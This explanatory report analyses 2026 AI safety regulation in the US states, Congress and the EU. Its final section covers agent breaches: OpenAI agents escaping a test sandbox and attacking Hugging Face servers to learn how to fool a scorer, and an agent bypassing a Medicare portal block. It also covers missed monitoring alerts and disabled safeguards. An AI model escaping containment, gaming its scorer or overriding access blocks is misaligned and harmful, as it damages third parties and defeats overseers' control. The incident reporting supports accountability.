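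Cruz argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. That warning is reasonable, because Warner was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without a roll-call vote, through a bill that did not yet have a number.

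Cruz was open to some legislation and said he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. On the morning of the signing, however, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

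Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. The bill is closer in design to the accord and also relies on outside assessors, but a federal official would license them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes its penalties.

| Measure | Who checks the company | When | If the company does not comply |
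|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The federal government | During the 30 days before release | No known penalty |
| September accord | An auditor the company hires | Unspecified | No penalty |
| Warner's bill | A board in the Commerce Department | At least 45 days before release | It breaks the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Federally licensed organisations | Audits that depend on the company's revenue and resources | Civil or criminal penalties; the commerce secretary can suspend development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

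### The argument over self-policing

When reporters asked Trump why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." His allies have better arguments. House Speaker Mike Johnson says that hurried regulation would make the US lose the race with China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that wanted to be responsible to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

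Sacks is right that no law stops a developer from hiring an auditor, but he overlooks the disadvantage of acting alone, which Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening its policy. The accord reduces that disadvantage a little because six competitors made the same promise together.

Self-policing can also be quick and flexible. The companies' last deadline comes about four months after the signing, while Congress could take years. The National Law Review says a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. Companies also sometimes hold back models voluntarily. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was cancelling the release of a model that had failed its internal safety tests, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*.

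Critics reply that nobody should have to depend on this. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of shareholder profit. His worry applies most to the decision whether to release a model with a known fault, which the accord leaves entirely to the company.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Republican senator Josh Hawley opposes letting the companies write the rules or giving them an antitrust exemption to work together. He wants them to be liable for reckless design and supports mandatory testing before release.

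The summer's breaches strengthen the case for outside checks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and some of those organisations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If victims cannot be relied on to report breaches, the public learns of them only when the company or its auditor discloses them.

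The China argument is also weak against a law that merely copied the accord. If the six companies are going to do these four things anyway, a legal duty to do them should hardly slow them down. The administration could answer that a law brings lawsuits and is hard to update as the technology changes, so it makes sense to try the audits first. The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". A trial period is a sensible way to find out what a law should require, but Congress would need to see the audit reports, and the companies have not promised to share them with outsiders.

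## Laws that turn safety frameworks into duties

The six companies that signed the White House accord face no penalty for ignoring it. But in California, the attorney general can sue a large developer that ignores its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois will soon have the same power. The European Union (EU) goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, regardless of what they promised in their frameworks.

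### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident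 to the office within 15 days.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover a chatbot that harms thousands of people one at a time with bad medical advice.

The definition also adopts one of the disputed baselines for measuring risk. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Availability from a rival's chatbot is not enough. Anthropic had the same rule in its 2023 policy and later relaxed it. The statutory rule only determines which risks the law covers. It does not prevent a company from considering rivals' models when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

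New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the original RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had itself determined to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

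A developer could have avoided the removed ban by concluding that the risk was reasonable. Still, it would have been the only rule in these state laws to stop a release because of the danger itself.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, still differs from California's in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and pay for that office's work. The law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else "may be responsible" for a catastrophe. A developer could use this argument against a customer that removed the developer's safeguards, though the law does not specify how a court should divide the blame.

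Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of its wording comes from California's law, but it also requires an annual independent audit.

| Law | Who is covered | What a large developer must publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Framework; risk summary for each model | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
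| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same thresholds | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Private auditor every year; state emergency agency; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
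| California SB 813 and AB 1405, from January 2027 | Organisations that assess AI; developers can volunteer for assessment | Apparently nothing new | Verification organisations and registered auditors | Apparently none for a developer that stays out |

The main penalties in the first three laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and would have to report a critical incident, but the attorney general could not seek the million-dollar penalty if the company failed to do so.

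### Auditors with and without a duty to hire them

An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this requirement among the provisions the bill's sponsors dropped to satisfy opponents. The law as passed requires a company to describe how it approaches outside assessment, which it could presumably do by writing that it seldom uses any.

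Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

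The developer sends the attorney general the same redacted copy that the public sees. If officials ask for the full report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. A private firm chosen by the developer may therefore be the only outsider that sees all the evidence.

The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". As under the White House accord, a developer with modest targets can pass more easily than one with ambitious targets. Unlike under the accord, a developer that skips the audit in Illinois breaks the law.

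California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets independent verification organisations assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a separate commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of that version.

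California will have a register of approved auditors, though developers need not hire one. A developer might use it to choose an auditor for the audit Illinois will require, since Illinois will have no register of its own. A developer that wanted a lenient auditor could still hire a firm that is not on California's register, provided the firm was competent and had no financial interest in the developer.

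### What the developers still write themselves

All three state laws require a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The last phrase gives developers some control over what the law expects of them. Suppose an industry has five large developers. All five test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, but only one protects its model weights against state hackers. Only the testing is a consensus practice, so the phrase gives the other four no reason to improve their security. If three of the five later stopped testing, the other two could argue that it was no longer a consensus practice.

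The developer also chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. California's legislature built on existing practice by making frameworks compulsory, with standards the companies had written themselves. It noted in the law that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice".

One good reason to leave the details to developers is that nobody yet knows the right numbers. If California had written the sixfold safety margin from Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, it might have kept enforcing that figure after Anthropic dropped it as too precise. A general duty also lets a careful company improve its methods without asking permission.

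The drawback is that a company may legally weaken its own framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently just say that its competitors are moving faster. If SB 53 had covered the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, the company would only have had to publish its new policy and its reasons, and it did publish both.

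The 30-day disclosure period may also let a company loosen a safeguard, release a model under the new rule the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that the framework public at the time of release was still binding, but the statutes do not make clear which version applies.

A company that must follow its framework can also use any exceptions the framework contains. OpenAI, for example, has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if rivals are careless. If that clause were in the framework it publishes under these laws, OpenAI could use it without violating the framework. But OpenAI keeps the clause in a separate document, so a court might have to decide which of its promises are legally binding.

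Even so, the laws bar a company from secretly departing from its framework. A company that wants to break one of its rules must first change the rule in writing and give reasons that investors, journalists and its own employees can read. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance, and in California and Illinois it may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a violation. But a developer's lawyers may respond by making the framework vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to violate.

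California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to keep a military model's risk assessment secret, the developer could probably leave the assessment out of its public report. All three states exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so their laws would not have helped either side in Anthropic's dispute.

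### Federal attempts to override the states

The three laws have effectively created a national standard because developers release their models in every state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this and calls it "reverse federalism". The Trump administration instead wants a single federal standard with light requirements.

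Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws to avoid "50 discordant" state standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and denied some federal broadband money to those with "onerous" AI laws.

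But a president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued this against each of the administration's attempts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To override one, the administration needs either a statute or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would support such a ruling. The FTC argued that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

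The administration may have achieved more through pressure. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill resembling California's law was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee unopposed but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

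The main House proposal comes from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, so the Act's effect on those laws would depend largely on whether a court considered the existing duties "new".

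On 19 November Trahan proposed that the bill override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Under this federal floor, Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal audits. Somebody would have to decide which law was stricter, which could be hard if a state required faster incident reports and the federal law required better auditors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances of a floor, though Trump could veto it. As of early December, no federal statute had overridden the state laws.

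Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade association CCIA, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December that businesses need a consistent national standard and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His best example was online child safety, where states require companies to verify ages but restrict the data they could use to do it. CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

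The argument is much weaker for the frontier laws, because they place few duties on small firms and a company can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each rule. For example, a report sent to every state within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

A better argument for a federal law is that a catastrophe would cross state borders and that federal agencies know more about weapons than an emergency office in Illinois. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, but he objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

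### The EU's rules for models and the products built on them

The EU AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. It distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, a product that someone builds with a model. The model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) each have their own duties.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

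Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The main difference from the state laws is the duty to mitigate, which a provider can violate even while fully following its own framework.

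Under Article 25, a firm further down the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a product's purpose so that the product becomes high-risk. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and many kinds of policing. The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

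Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system, even if it did not build the system, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and tell the provider if it sees a serious risk. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but those in Articles 53 to 55 have applied to new models since August 2025.

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

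It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a formal case since August. A quick fine was unlikely, because the Commission must first send the company preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission had also told companies that it would help those that signed its Code of Practice comply during the year before August 2026, and would enforce the rules fully afterwards.

### The Code of Practice and comparisons with rivals

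The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, the signatory examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets measurable levels of risk, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it normally sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasons.

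Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Code has no clause like OpenAI's that would let a signatory lower its safeguards because a rival has been careless. It does let a provider do less testing if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The provider must know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so it usually has to choose one of its own earlier models.

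A signatory could still compare itself with rivals indirectly, because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It might define a risk as acceptable if its model adds little to what is already available. But it would have to justify that definition to the AI Office, which can disagree and ultimately order changes. In California, the same company would only have to publish the definition.

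A signatory may also revise its framework but must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the revision leaves a systemic risk without adequate safeguards, the company has broken Article 55 even if it followed the correct procedure.

### Military uses and public buyers in the EU

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. The exclusion is understandable because EU members regard national security as their own responsibility, the law of war already governs the use of force, and the Act is mainly about product safety and fundamental rights.

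Because of this exclusion, the AI Act does not require a risk assessment, human oversight or logs when a European defence ministry buys a system that selects targets. Any such requirements have to come from national law, the military's own rules or the contract. If a ministry demanded a contract allowing "any lawful use", as the Pentagon did, a supplier could not rely on the Act to keep its own limits on use.

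Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies if the police later use the same system to investigate ordinary crimes. The exclusion also refers to systems, not models, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to armies and to ordinary businesses should still have its duties under Articles 53 to 55. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that a developer trains only for an army.

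For civilian purchases, a network of public buyers supported by the Commission has written model contractual clauses. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The full version requires the supplier to:

- manage risks throughout the life of the contract
- document the system and its training data
- build in logging and human oversight
- help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected
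- let the buyer audit its compliance

Public bodies don't have to use the clauses. They cover neither price nor general liability, so a buyer attaches them to an ordinary contract.

The EU clauses start from a stated purpose and add to what the supplier must build, explain and prove. They also give the buyer more power, mainly to carry out checks. This is almost the opposite of an "any lawful use" term, which widens what the government may do with a model and weakens the supplier's power to refuse. The GSA's first draft gave the US government both wide power to use models and power to check them. The final version moved closer to the European approach by tying use to the work in the contract.

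The European approach suits a buyer worried about a faulty product, but it would not satisfy an official worried that the product will refuse a lawful order. It also depends on the buyer having staff who can understand an audit. A small town without such staff might receive 200 pages of documentation and not read them.

A small supplier is better off in the EU than the company in the earlier Veterans Affairs example, which depended on whatever the model's developer chose to tell it. Article 53 gives a European firm that builds on a general-purpose model a legal basis for expecting information about the model's abilities and limits.

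### One model in California and the EU

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield earns $4 billion a year and trains a model called Wren with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells Wren in California and the EU and has signed the EU's Code. A Spanish software firm uses Wren to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to employers in Los Angeles and to a Dutch city council.

| What happens | Under California's SB 53 | Under the EU AI Act |
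|---|---|---|
| Larkfield releases Wren | It publishes its framework and a risk summary | It documents Wren, informs the Spanish firm, mitigates systemic risks and reports to the AI Office |
| The Spanish firm builds the hiring tool | No duty | It becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Employers use the tool | No duty | The Dutch council must oversee the tool, keep logs and act on serious risks |
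| Thieves copy Wren's weights, but nobody is hurt | Larkfield need not report a critical safety incident | Larkfield must report a serious incident, within five days under the Code |
| Larkfield weakens its framework | It publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | It sends the AI Office the new version within five business days and must still mitigate the risks |
| Larkfield breaks its duties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover, which is $120 million |

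The duties in the second and third rows begin only when the EU's high-risk rules apply. Suppose that after that date the tool is found to rank applicants over 55 too low. The Dutch council should stop using it and tell the Spanish firm, which has to correct it. If the cause lies in Wren, the firm can use Larkfield's documentation to look for it, although Larkfield might say that it warned against using Wren for hiring. SB 53 doesn't apply to this fault because it isn't a catastrophic risk, so an applicant in Los Angeles would have to rely on employment law.

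The theft is the more worrying case for California because SB 53 treats stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury. By then the state has lost the chance to prepare for the harm. Larkfield might tell the authorities earlier, but it would have a commercial reason to wait.

For a single violation, the EU's maximum fine is 120 times the $1 million penalty. That penalty is 0.025% of Larkfield's revenue. If delaying Wren by a week would cost $77 million in sales, the penalty alone would hardly persuade Larkfield to wait. A public lawsuit would probably worry it more, especially if its customers included banks and hospitals. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to influence companies on its own, provided they believe the Commission will impose it.

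These penalties go to public authorities, not to victims. The New York and Illinois laws expressly give private citizens no right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A person injured by Wren would have to sue under ordinary liability law. In the EU, that law is becoming more useful to injured people because a revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers goods placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person could then seek compensation from Larkfield for a defective model without proving that the company was careless.

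## Who answered for the 2026 breaches by AI agents

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had broken into other organisations' computers. The developers apologised and changed their practices. No court seems to have held any of them liable, and no victim appears to have received compensation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

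Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked it on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full capability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

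Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company closed the flaws, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own computers.

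On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They told Hugging Face the same day, and OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

OpenAI was quick to notify the victim once it knew, but it took a week after the attack ended to find out. It had also had several warnings before the attack:

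- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July.

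OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not understand the significance of the message board, but it concedes that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are now supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but detecting this attack is an easy test because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying it. At Hugging Face, a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

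### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually good access in some respects. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the main model involved or look directly at data on OpenAI's systems.

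OpenAI set the period that the outside reviewers examined and agreed with them on seven questions. These did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the attack or whether its remedies were adequate. The reviewers could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless, which a court would probably want to know. OpenAI's own report is the main public source on the missed warnings. It deserves some credit for publishing them, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the list is complete.

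OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR wrote that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

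METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the evidence. The researchers checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The reports agree on most of the events and differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate answers within hours, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI also describes this motive, but the phrase "looking up solutions" makes the attack sound more like ordinary cheating. The agents gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

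METR estimated that about 700 agents took part and reported that their instructions had told them to use only one specified flaw in the target software. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt, and METR's account partly fills that gap. The instruction helps OpenAI because it shows that the company had not asked for an attack on anyone else.

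METR wants more access in future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst, with permission to run the models and study their training data. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, asked for the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The board can investigate without an airline's invitation, and the airline cannot exclude questions about its own maintenance.

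### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

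OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

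Agency staff read the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the flaw on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed it first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
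| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |
| Who investigated | Hugging Face and outside specialists; OpenAI and the security firm CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood for the agents' behaviour | OpenAI; Services Australia with the Australian Signals Directorate; a government task force |
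| Who paid | Apparently each company for its own response | Apparently OpenAI for its review and the government for its own |

The portal stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. OpenAI said nothing for 29 of those days, and the agency's handling of the email took another five. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same flaw in the meantime.

As the portal's owner, the government also had to keep the system secure, act on the warning and decide whom to tell. Australian law gives Services Australia 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information, but IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. That deadline probably did not apply to the Medicare portal breach, because there was no sign that the AI agent had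 reached personal information.

On 18 September the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The portal had already been offline for three days, so there was less need for secrecy to keep others from exploiting the flaw. His staff were still checking their logs, which justifies a short delay.

### The Australian hearing

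Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but should have told the affected parties much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

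OpenAI volunteered information that Australia would probably not have found by itself, and a harsh response might lead other developers to look less carefully for breaches. But a system that relies on intruders to report themselves gives the public very little protection, and OpenAI had already waited four weeks.

OpenAI now notifies victims even when it has only partial information. Kwon said the company had told the New South Wales government about a more recent breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on its review of old tests.

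The hearing led to no immediate penalty. The government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting of AI security incidents compulsory, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Misconfigured tests and the contractor's share

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during misconfigured tests. Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks, ran some of the tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to a brief account in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life.

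Anthropic then searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches like the Medicare one and told the Australian inquiry that it had found none involving the country's government websites. It isn't clear who paid for the damage at the companies whose systems the models entered, or how the developers and Irregular divided the cost.

A contractor that misconfigures a test can bear much of the blame for a resulting breach. Suppose a contractor tells a model to attack a practice company but accidentally leaves the test connected to the internet, and the model attacks a real company with a similar name. The model has roughly followed its instructions, and the contractor's mistake is the direct cause. OpenAI could not shift the blame for the Hugging Face attack in this way, because it ran the test itself and its agents broke out of the test environment.

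The developer is still partly responsible in this example. It chose the contractor, supplied a model that could break into real companies, and may have switched off the safeguards. It could also have required an independent check of the network before the test began. A developer that receives the transcripts but doesn't read them can't easily claim it was an innocent customer.

Under ordinary US law, a company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. It can be liable if the work is especially dangerous or if it was careless in choosing or supervising the contractor. If a breach cost $20 million and the contractor had $5 million in insurance and few other assets, the victim would recover most of its loss only if the developer was liable too. The contract between the developer and the contractor might settle which of them finally pays, but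 it would not bind the victim.

### The American inquiries

The FTC had taken early steps towards investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The agency also planned to question senior executives.

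The inquiry also covers METR, according to Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*, which cites Reuters. METR may hold evidence which OpenAI did not let it publish. Developers may share less with outside evaluators if a regulator can later demand what the evaluators saw.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that the company intended harm. If OpenAI had advertised its testing as secure while its staff knew otherwise, that could be deceptive. But the law protects consumers, and neither Hugging Face nor an Australian agency is an obvious one. The FTC would have to show a likely injury to people indirectly affected, such as Hugging Face's users. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

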